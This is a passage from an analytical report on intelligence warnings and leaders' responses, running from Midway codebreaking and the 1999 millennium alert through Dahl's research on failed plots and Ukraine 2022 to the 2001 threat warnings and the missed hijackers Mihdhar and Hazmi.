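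*A Priceless Advantage*, an official account in the United States Cryptologic History series, describes how codebreakers uncovered Japan's plan. Japanese messages used letter codes for places, and codes beginning with A stood for American locations, such as AK for Pearl Harbor. In March, analysts in the Philippines identified AF as Midway. On May 8, Hypo reported that Japan had formed a striking force around four carriers. On May 13, codebreakers read a ship's request for charts of Hawaiian and Alaskan waters. On May 18, they read that the carriers' commander planned to attack from roughly the northwest, launching his planes 50 miles from AF.

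The codebreakers at Hypo still needed the date, which Japan disguised with a separate cipher. They broke that cipher on May 25 and worked out that Japan would strike the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on June 3 and Midway on June 4. On May 27 Edwin Layton, the intelligence officer who had assumed in December that the missing carriers were near Japan, told Nimitz that the attack would probably come on the morning of June 4, on a bearing of 325 degrees. The same day, Japan introduced a new cipher that made almost all later messages unreadable. If it had done so at the start of May, the Navy would have missed most of the plan.

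The best-known episode concerns whether AF meant Midway. Around May 19, Hawaii reportedly used an undersea cable to tell the Midway garrison to complain by uncoded radio that it was short of water. On May 22, Melbourne published its translation of a Japanese report that AF had only enough water for two weeks. *A Priceless Advantage* cautions that there is no direct evidence for the story of the trick. The Japanese report still ended the argument over AF, but it could not rule out deception, because Japan would also have called Midway AF in false messages about an attack.

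### Who doubted the warning

Some offices in Washington doubted the warning until the water report arrived, but Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the whole United States Fleet, was largely persuaded before then, contrary to the usual story. At first he worried about the carriers in the South Pacific, and on May 12 he wanted their aircraft to operate from land. But on May 14 he listed an attack on the line from Midway to Oahu among Japan's possible moves, and by May 16, six days before the water report, he and Nimitz agreed almost completely.

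The doubters worked below King, in the Washington codebreaking unit and the war plans staff under Admiral Kelly Turner. On May 15 analysts there thought the force leaving Japan was bound for northeast Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. They had some reason to be confused, because two messages about the Japanese base at Truk seemed to reveal a second striking force but actually described where ships would gather after Midway. Some in Washington thought AF meant Samoa, Hawaii or the West Coast.

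Turner also used his rank to settle a disagreement over evidence. Around May 20 he ordered all three codebreaking units to "assume that Admiral Turner's views are correct" on a disputed point about one Japanese command, unless their files showed otherwise. Analysts in both Washington offices often did not know what King and Nimitz had already decided.

The Army commander in Hawaii, General Delos Emmons, expected an attack on Oahu, which he was responsible for defending. He advised Nimitz to plan for what Japan could do, not for what it reportedly intended. The advice was sensible, and close to what Copple recommends after studying Israel's failures, but following it before Midway would have kept the fleet too close to Oahu. Nimitz assigned Captain James Steele to argue against the intelligence officers at every opportunity. Steele never gave him enough reason to change his mind, and after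 the battle Emmons apologized with a very large bottle of champagne.

General Marshall worried that the evidence was too good. One Japanese unit had given Midway as its postal address, which seemed to him "a little bit too thick", according to testimony quoted in *The Battle of Midway* (Wirtz, 2025). Analysts usually have to overcome doubts about vague evidence, but very precise evidence can make them suspect that an enemy planted it.

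### Why Nimitz acted

Wirtz thinks Nimitz's response was as rare an achievement as Layton's forecast. The analysts knew to warn Nimitz, who knew that responding was his job. He had reason to distrust officers who had failed to foresee Pearl Harbor, so he and his staff learned how those officers reached their conclusions. He also had authority that Kimmel had lacked. An emergency order in mid-May gave him control of all military forces in Hawaii, including the Army's bombers, so neither service had to guess any longer what the other was doing.

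Nimitz acted before his intelligence was complete. On May 16, nine days before Hypo worked out the date, he called two carriers back from the South Pacific. Repair crews then patched up a third, the *Yorktown*, in a few days, although the first estimate had been months. He stationed the carriers where they could defend Midway but also protect Pearl Harbor if the forecast was wrong. This made a false alarm less harmful, so moving the fleet made sense even at a lower probability of attack.

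Japan had a warning too. Its radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent and suspected that an American force was at sea. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the operation, did not pass this on to his carriers. *A Priceless Advantage* suggests that he either assumed they had heard it from Tokyo or refused to break radio silence.

The size of the victory at Midway is a poor measure of how much the warning helped the Americans. Wirtz (2026) argues in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost* that Japan's mistakes also contributed. Japan brought four carriers when it might have brought more, and it left them exposed to repeated air attacks. By his count, six American strikes failed to hit a carrier before the seventh destroyed three.

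### Better evidence or better listeners

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, inferred from Pearl Harbor and Midway that better evidence explained the different outcomes. In 1941 commanders had fragments that supported many explanations, but in 1942 they had the target, the date and the direction of attack. If Levite is right, governments should worry less about how leaders interpret warnings and more about collecting better intelligence. Layton's record supports this view, because he was wrong in December 1941 and right in May 1942, after codebreakers had given him much more information.

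Levite's inference conflicts with Betts's view that victims of surprise usually have substantial evidence and fail to respond to it. Betts replied in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). One weakness of the comparison is that the United States was at peace before Pearl Harbor and at war before Midway. In May 1942 the Americans no longer had to judge whether Japan would fight, and they had no reason to hold back for fear of provoking it. Command arrangements in Hawaii had also changed. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the evidence mattered.

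A closer comparison comes from within the Midway campaign. Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the naval force defending Alaska, received intelligence from the same codebreakers about the Aleutian half of Japan's operation. Nimitz warned him that one Japanese group was heading for Kiska and another possibly for Attu. Theobald thought the messages were a trick to draw him west. He placed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, far to the east of both islands, and Japan occupied them.

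Theobald might not have been able to stop the landings anyway. But he and Nimitz had intelligence from the same source, and only Nimitz believed it. Good evidence was probably necessary at Midway, but Theobald's decision shows that it was not enough.

### The millennium alert

On November 30, 1999, Jordanian intelligence overheard Abu Zubaydah, an ally of Osama bin Laden, tell a Palestinian extremist, "The time for training is over." Jordanian police arrested the Palestinian and 15 others. Searches turned up 71 drums of acid for bombs, which the group planned to use against a hotel in Amman, border crossings into Israel and Christian holy sites.

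*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes Washington's response. The CIA warned that the plot was probably part of a larger series of attacks timed for the new year. On December 8 cabinet-level officials told a counterterrorism group under Richard Clarke of the White House staff to plan how to disrupt them. Clarke's group met daily, and Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, recalled that the cabinet-level officials met constantly.

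CIA director George Tenet spoke to 20 foreign counterparts, and authorities moved against suspected terrorists in eight countries. American officials also threatened the Taliban, who were sheltering bin Laden in Afghanistan, and asked Pakistan's ruler for help, but neither effort worked. At home the FBI alerted all its field offices, but national security adviser Sandy Berger saw no need yet to alarm the public.

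On December 14 an Algerian named Ahmed Ressam set out from Canada with explosives in the trunk of a rented car. He had trained in Afghanistan and planned to bomb Los Angeles International Airport. American immigration officers in Victoria, British Columbia, checked his passport, which was genuine but in a false name, and let him board a ferry to Port Angeles, Washington. There a customs inspector, Diana Dean, noticed he was nervous and sent him for a second inspection. He ran when an officer began to search him. Inspectors thought the white powder in the car was drugs until one of them opened a black box and found a timer.

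When a lawyer later asked Dean why she had stopped Ressam, she credited her "training and experience". The commission concluded that the national alert apparently played no part in his detention. But his arrest greatly expanded the alert inside the United States. The FBI asked for an unprecedented number of special wiretaps and followed leads to Brooklyn and Montreal. Its officials also briefed the White House in person about investigations they normally kept to themselves, though they stopped when the alert ended.

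The commission describes three attacks planned for this period, and the alert stopped none of them. Jordan broke up the first plot, which set off the alert, and Dean stopped the second. In the third, on January 3, al Qaeda tried to blow up an American destroyer, USS *The Sullivans*, in the Yemeni port of Aden, but the attackers' boat sank under the weight of its explosives. They recovered their equipment without the Americans noticing. That October al Qaeda used a boat bomb against another destroyer in Aden, USS *Cole*, killing 17 sailors.

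The alert may have prevented other attacks, since some of the people detained abroad might have carried them out, but nobody can know how many. Clarke later reported a shared conclusion that these efforts had not "put too much of a dent" in bin Laden's network. CIA managers calculated that the alert had used up their Counterterrorist Center's money for the whole fiscal year, so the government could not easily have kept it going.

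### Dahl's two conditions

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that preventing an attack takes specific tactical warning and leaders who are receptive to it. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), a Belfer Center policy brief, he says he thinks agencies usually haven't collected the vital information yet, and he rejects the common view that they already have it and only need more imagination, better strategic intelligence or a new structure to "connect the dots".

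The two conditions are connected. Dahl says in START's *Dr Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure* that a leader will not accept even a great piece of analysis without "some darn solid evidence". More precise intelligence can therefore make leaders more receptive, which makes it hard to measure the effect of either condition separately. But sometimes only one condition is present, and two such cases fit Dahl's theory. Theobald had fairly precise warning and did not believe it. In December 1999 senior officials were very receptive but had no specific warning about Ressam.

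Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares Pearl Harbor with Midway and adds shorter cases from the Cold War and after. It then compares the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the September 11 attacks with a terrorist plot that the FBI stopped in New York in 1993. According to Sculerati's review of the book, the main difficulty in the military cases was persuading commanders to accept the intelligence, but a lack of specific intelligence mattered just as much in the terrorist cases.

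Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel, suggests a reason for this difference that Dahl does not examine. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while police and prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court and may set aside anything weaker. Dahl could have tested this with terrorist attacks on military targets, such as the *Cole*, but the book leaves them out.

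One of Dahl's better comparisons is between two 1993 plots in New York. In February, extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the FBI arrested another group that was mixing explosives to attack the United Nations headquarters, two tunnels and other landmarks. The same agencies that failed to stop the first plot stopped the second, so reorganization cannot explain the change. Dahl argues that the bombing pushed police to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen. The FBI also had an informant inside the second group.

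Bar-Joseph and McDermott, who study the role of personality, pair three surprises with later events in the same wars. Gustafson (2019), in a review of *Intelligence success and failure*, reports that in two of the three pairs leaders learned from the first surprise and avoided a second. This suggests that leaders can become more receptive to warnings, but these leaders did so only after suffering a surprise.

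### What 176 failed plots show

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers a much larger group of cases. Dahl used press reports, court records and government statements to list every unsuccessful plot he could find against American targets from 1987 to October 2010, except those in Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its targets and did no significant damage. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of the 176 plots. Another 15 failed when the attackers tried to carry them out, the plotters called off 9, and 24 had unclear or disputed causes of failure.

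The clearest results come from the 89 plots stopped inside the United States. More than one factor could contribute to stopping a plot:

| What helped stop the plot | Domestic plots |
|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officers | 8 |
| Intelligence from overseas | 7 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 |
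| Other police work | 6 |
| Threats the plotters made publicly | 5 |

Human sources helped in about three-quarters of the domestic cases. Most of these sources were ordinary. In 2006, men later convicted of plotting to attack Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, took a video of their weapons training to an electronics store to be copied, and a worried employee called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests. Dahl classifies Ressam's arrest as a chance encounter.

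Dahl acknowledges an important limitation in studying only plots that failed. If the FBI also had informants near three-quarters of the groups whose attacks succeeded, his figure would not show whether informants prevent attacks. Studies that look only at failures of warning have the same problem. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, part of a later project, improves on this by including completed attacks. It covers 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017.

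Some of the plots might never have become attacks. Dahl's examples include six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al Qaeda training camp but were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them. Defense lawyers often argue that informants pushed their clients toward crimes they would not otherwise have committed. If the lawyers are sometimes right, Dahl's list overstates both the number of real plots and the value of informants. His evidence still counts against the idea that brilliant analysis usually stops terrorists, because many of the investigations began with someone who saw or heard something specific.

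### Strategic warning in the Bergen case

Proctor finds that none of the sixteen cases in the Norwegian collection contradicts Dahl, and that they generally support Dahl's emphasis on tactical warning and receptive leaders. But he thinks Norway's decision to block the sale of Bergen Engines also shows that strategic warning can be highly effective. Much of the response came before there was a specific threat, when strategic warning led to the law that the government later used.

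Even a willing government with a specific warning could have done little without the legal power to intervene. Dahl's theory therefore needs a third condition, that leaders have an effective response available. Strategic warning can help provide such a response. Nimitz also met this condition, since he had carriers to send.

Bergen was an easier case than most. A new legal power costs much less than mobilizing an army, so leaders could accept it on vague evidence. A company sale also takes time and leaves a paper trail, while a military attacker tries to hide the date. The case gives little reason to expect the same response when early precautions are expensive and the enemy keeps secrets well.

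### Ukraine in 2022 and what counts as success

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US government had a detailed warning and believed it, which met both of Dahl's conditions. It sent the CIA's director to Moscow and made an unusual amount of intelligence public, but Russia still invaded.

The French and German governments heard the American warnings but were not convinced. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told the newspaper *Le Monde* that March that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Bruno Kahl, who ran Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The French made much the same mistake as Acheson, who thought it would be madness for China to enter the Korean War. Both assumed their opponent would share their view of what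 was sensible.

Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* notes that Ukraine's resilience surprised both Russia and the United States. American officials had correctly predicted that Russia would invade but misjudged how the war would go.

A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, considers the warning a success but the response a failure. He points out that governments imposed the most important sanctions and greatly increased arms shipments only after Russia invaded. He blames this partly on incentives, because a leader who acts on a false alarm faces visible consequences, while many people share the blame for inaction. But he does not show that earlier action would have stopped Russia. Arms might have made invading harder, but sanctions imposed in advance would no longer have worked as a threat.

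The same officer led an intelligence team at a large company, which moved its people before the invasion. That warning succeeded because the company only needed to get its people out of danger. Nimitz did not prevent an attack either, but he had enough ships to ambush the attackers. Ikani would judge success by degree, which makes more sense here than asking only whether war came. The United States had ruled out fighting Russia over Ukraine, so even with a perfect warning it could use only threats, sanctions, weapons and publicity. It used publicity early and well, but it sent too few weapons before the invasion, perhaps partly because it expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

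## The threat warnings of summer 2001 and the response to them

In the summer of 2001, American officials knew that al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network, was preparing a large attack, but not where, when or how. They knew less than they would before Russia invaded Ukraine, when they knew who would attack whom. On September 11, nineteen al Qaeda members hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The fullest account of the warnings is the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report titled *The System Was Blinking Red*, after a remark by CIA director George Tenet.

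### Six months of reports

The CIA informed President George W. Bush through the President's Daily Brief, a set of six to eight short articles that only a handful of officials saw. Between January 20 and September 10, more than 40 of these articles, or about one every six days, related to bin Laden. They made up about 3 percent of the roughly 1,400 articles Bush would have received, assuming six briefs a week with seven articles in each. The attorney general, the FBI director and Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, received a less detailed CIA publication written for a wider group.

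By spring, officials were receiving more threat reports than at any time since the millennium alert. Many of the early reports concerned Abu Zubaydah, whom Jordanian intelligence had overheard in 1999, and CIA analysts thought he might strike in Israel, Saudi Arabia or India. In May an informant told the FBI about a plan to attack London, Boston and New York. An anonymous caller told an American embassy that bin Laden's supporters would attack the United States with "high explosives", but nobody could confirm the claim. On May 24 alone, officials dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that after the expected attacks "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them".

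Threat reporting peaked in June and July. On June 28 Clarke told Rice that signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo" and that he expected a major attack in July. According to one report, something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. The Hoover Institution mentions 33 communications that summer indicating a possible imminent attack, though it warns against judging them apart from everything else officials were reading.

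Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, was not convinced by the warnings and asked whether bin Laden might be trying to study how the United States reacted. The question was sensible, and Clarke and the CIA had considered something similar, but they had decided that al Qaeda's activity was too sophisticated to be only psychological warfare. A senior official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center later said that he and a colleague had considered resigning so they could go public.

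In mid-July, reports began to indicate that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by two months. On July 27, Clarke told Rice that the surge of reports about a near-term attack had stopped, but he urged her to keep readiness high through August. The reported delay fits September 11 closely, but the commission could not say for certain that any of the summer's threat reports related to that plot.

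### Precautions abroad

On June 21 Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, put American troops in six countries on their highest level of alert. The Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed its embassy in Yemen. The CIA told its station chiefs to press foreign governments to break up al Qaeda cells, which led to operations involving 20 countries. Those governments detained several suspects, which may have prevented attacks on two or three American embassies. When Bush attended a summit in Genoa in July, Italy closed the airspace over the city and put antiaircraft batteries at its airport.

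Some of these measures responded to a specific threat, as in Yemen. Others required only a general belief that Americans in the region were in danger, because commanders already knew how to protect a fleet or a base. When July 4, a predicted date, passed without an attack, Clarke's interagency Counterterrorism Security Group decided to keep the alert going.

### The July 5 meeting and the notices at home

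On July 5 Clarke met with representatives of the FBI, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the immigration service, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and Customs. The CIA briefed them mainly on threats overseas. Nobody asked the agencies how they planned to respond or told them what the White House expected.

Attendees told the commission that they had been told not to disseminate what they heard. They understood this to mean that they could brief their superiors but could not send advisories to their field offices. An official of the National Security Council, which Clarke's group belonged to, remembered a looser instruction to take the information back and "do what you can", subject to the rules on classified material. The immigration service's representative probably thought that some information could go to the field, because she asked for a summary to share with field offices,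 but she never received it.

Other notices did reach police and airlines. Clarke, in *Testimony of Richard A. Clarke* (2004), says that his group agreed on warnings to federal agencies, state and local police, airlines and airports that an attack could take place in the United States. The commission does not dispute that such warnings existed, but it shows how little they asked of anyone:

- **April 13.** The FBI asked its field offices for information on Sunni extremists, without suggesting a threat inside the country.
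- **July 2.** The FBI told federal agencies and police that it had "no information indicating a credible threat of terrorist attack in the United States". It added that an attack there was possible and asked for "extreme vigilance", but suggested no specific steps to prevent one.
- **July 19.** Thomas Pickard, the acting FBI director, told the heads of his field offices to have evidence teams ready in case of an attack. He did not ask them to look for plots.
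- **July 31.** The FAA alerted the aviation industry to possible attacks, particularly in the Arabian Peninsula or Israel, and said it had no credible evidence of specific plans against American civil aviation.

The FAA could have ordered airlines to change their procedures, but none of the few orders it issued that summer increased security at checkpoints or on board aircraft. Between May 1 and September 11 it gave 27 security briefings to particular airlines. Two covered hijackings overseas, and none covered suicide hijackings. The FAA had given airlines and airports a CD-ROM that did mention suicide hijackings, but it said there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

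Senior officials thought the FBI was doing more than it was. Rice believed it had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists and contact informants. The FBI later found no record of such an order apart from the April message, which did not ask for surveillance. Attorney General John Ashcroft, who oversaw the FBI, assumed it was doing what it needed to, and later acknowledged that this had been a dangerous assumption. Pickard said Ashcroft had told him he did not want to hear about the threats anymore, which Ashcroft denied. Either way, Ashcroft never asked the FBI what it was doing about the threats. Admiral Kimmel and General Short had made similar assumptions about each other in 1941.

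### The August 6 brief

Bush had asked his CIA briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered with an article in the President's Daily Brief of August 6, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the country.

Most of the article covered the past, including bin Laden's statements in 1997 and 1998, the embassy bombings in Africa and Ahmed Ressam's plan to bomb Los Angeles airport. The CIA said it had been unable to confirm a 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of prisoners. The newer information was that the FBI had seen suspicious activity that could mean preparations for a hijacking or another kind of attack, and that people had recently been watching federal buildings in New York. The CIA and FBI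 were still investigating the May call about explosives, and the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations that it considered related to bin Laden.

Bush told the commission that the article was historical and that he had found the 70 investigations heartening. Two CIA analysts who worked on it had hoped to show that the threat was current and serious. The text supports both readings, and such ambiguity is one of the obstacles Betts describes. The figure of 70 was a weaker basis for reassurance, because the CIA had repeated what the FBI said and nobody had checked what the investigations involved.

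Bush also said that if his advisers had told him of a cell in the United States, they would have moved against it. In other words, he was waiting for tactical warning, while the CIA was giving him strategic warning. The article warranted a different response, such as asking each domestic agency what it would do if the threat were real. Clarke's group did not meet about it, and the commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed a possible al Qaeda attack in the United States again before September 11. The version sent to other officials the day after Bush received the article had the same title but left out the hijackings, the buildings in New York, the May call and the 70 investigations.

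Outside researchers still cannot compare this article with most of the others Bush saw. The commission wrote a 7,000-word summary of three years of briefs that mentioned bin Laden, al Qaeda or Afghanistan. Agencies were still reviewing the summary for release in February 2026, according to *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), a post by the federal Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB). The board also wants the government to release the commission's interviews with Rice and Clarke.

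### Why the domestic agencies did so little

One of the two causes the commission gives is a gap between the agencies' responsibilities. The CIA and the National Security Agency watched for attacks on Americans abroad, while the FBI and other domestic agencies waited for evidence of sleeper cells, terrorists already settled in the country. The commission wrote that "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets," and the hijackers were foreigners who had entered the United States to attack it.

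Officials had some reason to expect an attack overseas. Al Qaeda had recently bombed two embassies and a destroyer abroad, and most of the specific reports pointed to foreign targets. Clarke testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Eighth Public Hearing* that the CIA thought an attack most likely in Saudi Arabia and possible in Israel. Clarke himself thought it might well come in the United States, mainly because of the plots of 1999. The lack of reports about a domestic plot did not reassure him, because he did not think the FBI would know if there was one.

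The other cause was that domestic agencies had no plan for such threats, and nobody told them to write one. Roger Cressey, a member of Clarke's staff, told the commission that agencies working overseas had experience with these threats and a "playbook" for them. Clarke had about a dozen staff members, no budget and no power to direct any department. At the hearing he said that his position gave him "all of the responsibility and none of the authority". Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, did not think it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies and relied on Clarke's group to do it.

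The FAA and the immigration service knew from Clarke's group that an attack might come in the United States, yet they changed little. A better estimate of where al Qaeda would strike would probably have made them more worried, but airport screeners and border inspectors would not have learned from it what to do differently.

### A method that nobody applied

American intelligence agencies had spent decades after Pearl Harbor working out how to detect a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, another chapter of the report, reduces their methods to four steps and compares them with what the Counterterrorist Center did about aircraft:

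1. **Imagine how an enemy might attack.** The center never analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. If analysts had planned such an attack from al Qaeda's side, the commission believes they would soon have found its main difficulty, which was recruiting someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.
2. **Choose indicators.** This difficulty suggests what to look for, such as suspected terrorists training to fly large jets or trying to buy flight simulators. The center chose no indicators for this kind of attack.
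3. **Collect information on the indicators.** Nobody told other agencies to watch for flight training. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about the number of people of investigative interest at Arizona's aviation schools. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Tenet heard about the arrest in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he saw it as an FBI case, and nobody connected it with the summer's threats.
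4. **Prepare defenses.** Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation experts analyzed how to protect aircraft from hijackers who meant to use them as weapons. They could have considered stronger cockpit doors, more names on no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and new instructions for crews.

The commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried", except in analysis of al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

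"Imagination" only partly describes what was missing. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and had no system for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways bin Laden might use an airliner. Its analysts judged this unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Like Israel's Concept, this judgment was a reasonable inference from a wrong assumption about what the enemy wanted. People in several offices had taken the first step of imagining such an attack, but nobody went on to the other three.

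The method would also have produced false alarms. The FAA pointed out at the time that it was not unusual for students from the Middle East to attend American flight schools, so flight training alone would have been a weak indicator. The Phoenix agent was more worried about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots. The commission does not believe that following his recommendations would have uncovered the plot, but it thinks his memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

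### What vague warnings could justify

Officials from both administrations said in their defense that the warnings gave them too little to act on. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, testified that he knew of no "actionable intelligence" that would have let the United States capture or kill bin Laden, according to PBS (2004). He added that nobody he knew believed killing bin Laden in the weeks before the attack would have prevented it. Samuel Berger, President Bill Clinton's former national security adviser, said that nothing he saw made an attack with aircraft seem more likely than truck bombs or assassinations. Clarke said in the analysts' defense that there had been tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of reports of terrorist threats over five or six years, and that the few about aircraft as weapons were old.

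The lack of detail was a handicap because a warning that doesn't specify a method makes most specific defenses harder to justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials were 80 percent sure of a major attack within months and saw a one-in-ten chance that it would come at home. The probability of an attack at home would be 8 percent, which would justify any precaution that prevented the loss and cost less than 8 percent of it. But searching more airline passengers helps only if the attackers choose aircraft. If aircraft are one of ten equally likely methods, the probability of such an attack at home is 0.8 percent, and the searches are worthwhile only if they cost less than 0.8 percent of the loss.

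Some precautions work against many methods of attack. FBI offices could have questioned informants and followed known suspects without knowing whether the weapon would be a truck or an airplane, and border inspectors could have looked harder at certain travelers. Dahl's study of failed plots suggests that such ordinary work is what usually stops terrorists. The FBI was short of analysts. Dale Watson, its head of counterterrorism, said he wished he had had 500 looking at the bin Laden threat instead of two, but the bureau could have ordered its field offices to do this work without more analysts.

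Clarke, the official who had pressed hardest for action, also conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attack even if the administration had adopted it at once. But his proposals of January 2001 were mostly about Afghanistan. They included aid to the Taliban's opponents and more flights by Predator surveillance drones, and they came from a plan meant to take at least three years. His concession is therefore little evidence about whether better precautions at American airports and borders would have worked. One commissioner, Bob Kerrey, disagreed with him even about Afghanistan and told him that following his advice would have substantially reduced the risk.

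The 9/11 Commission says al Qaeda made mistakes that vigilant agencies might have exploited, particularly in August, when the FBI belatedly began searching for two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. It does not claim that greater vigilance would have stopped the plot.

Some scholars and officials put more of the blame on policymakers. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence official, wrote for the blog Page 99 Test (2011) that the attack happened "despite strong strategic warning from intelligence". In *Did the Terrorist Attacks of 11 September 2001 Confirm the Thesis...*, an article on the claim that intelligence failures are inevitable, Seet argues that the agencies gave political and strategic warning but not tactical warning, and that the surprise was therefore as much a failure of policy as of intelligence.

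Their claim is stronger for the general danger from al Qaeda than for the danger at home. In a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies had predicted terrorist attacks in the United States and listed Wall Street, the Capitol and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. But they updated it only once, in 1997, and the update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and al Qaeda in none. They completed no further national estimate on terrorism before the attack. In 2001 policymakers had many urgent reports, but no recent document that set out how large the danger was and made the departments debate it.

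### Priorities and perceptions

Parker and Stern (2002), in *Blindsided?*, ask why a government with so many warnings was so unprepared. They consider psychological and organizational explanations, as well as ones they call "agenda-political," which concern how problems compete for leaders' attention.

There is good evidence of such competition. In late January 2001 Clarke asked for an urgent meeting of cabinet-level officials on al Qaeda. The administration sent the subject to their deputies, who started meeting in April and considered it together with Pakistan's democracy, nuclear weapons in South Asia and the drug trade. According to Clarke, the deputies finished in July, but the cabinet members' calendar was full, and many went on vacation in August. The cabinet members met on September 4. By contrast, cabinet-level officials had met throughout December 1999. The Carnegie Endowment (2004),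 a research institute, says that missile defense was the administration's top security priority before the attack. In the two months before September 11, five cabinet members went to Moscow to persuade Russia to abandon the treaty that restricted missile defense.

Clarke said the administration treated terrorism as important but not urgent. He was disappointed with the administration and had asked for another job by June, but the dates he cites support his account of the policy review's slow pace. They are less useful for explaining the response to the summer's threats. An earlier cabinet meeting would have discussed his strategy for Afghanistan, and the FAA would still have had no plan for suicide hijackers unless someone at the meeting had asked for one.

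According to Moretti's *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks*, the political scientist Daniel Byman thinks errors of thinking about al Qaeda were worse among policymakers than among intelligence analysts. Byman argues that analysts may identify a new problem correctly without changing policymakers' beliefs enough for them to deal with it. The commission reached a similar judgment about Clinton and Bush. Both said they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous, but the commission did not believe they had grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon.

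Before September 11, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Clarke wrote to Rice on September 4 that some officials implicitly saw the network as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. If they were right, he added, existing policy might be proportionate. In the same note he asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. He did not write "thousands", so even an official who took the warnings seriously underestimated the scale of the danger.

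Byman also writes that when everyone shares a problem, "no particular person considers it his or her job to act", which better perception would not solve. Ashcroft, Rice and the agencies at the July 5 meeting all knew that an attack might be coming, and each had some reason to think that the next step was someone else's responsibility.

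## The missed hijackers of 2000 and 2001 and the finding that no one was in charge

Most threat reports in the summer of 2001 gave no names and no places in the United States. But the government already had the names of two of the five men who would crash American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March 2000 that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not start looking for them until the end of August 2001.

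Investigators reconstructed what happened to this information from cables, emails and computer records. The fullest accounts are the 9/11 Commission's report and *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of a review by the Justice Department's inspector general. Both use invented first names for most of the officers.

### Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok

In late 1999, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) studied communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and concluded that several members of "an operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) explains that they had only three first names: Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. According to *Staff Statement 2*, an earlier paper by the commission's staff, American officials in Pakistan, where Nawaf was staying, were following the situation by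 December 31.

The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname, Hazmi, in its own database. But it thought its job was to support agencies such as the CIA, not to research identities, and it "waited to be asked", in the 9/11 Commission's words. An official who had the surname could have learned from the State Department that Hazmi also had an American visa, issued in the same Saudi city as Mihdhar's and on almost the same day.

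The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al Mihdhar and tracked him to Kuala Lumpur, where he arrived on January 5, 2000. It also obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry U.S. visa. He had given New York as his destination on the visa application.

One morning "Dwight", an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit, began writing a report to tell the FBI about the visa. That afternoon "Michelle", the CIA desk officer on the case, added a note asking him to hold off for now, and attributed the instruction to the unit's deputy chief, "John". Dwight could not send the report without a supervisor's permission. About a week later he emailed John: "Is this a no go or should I remake it in some way." Investigators found no reply, and the CIA never sent the report.

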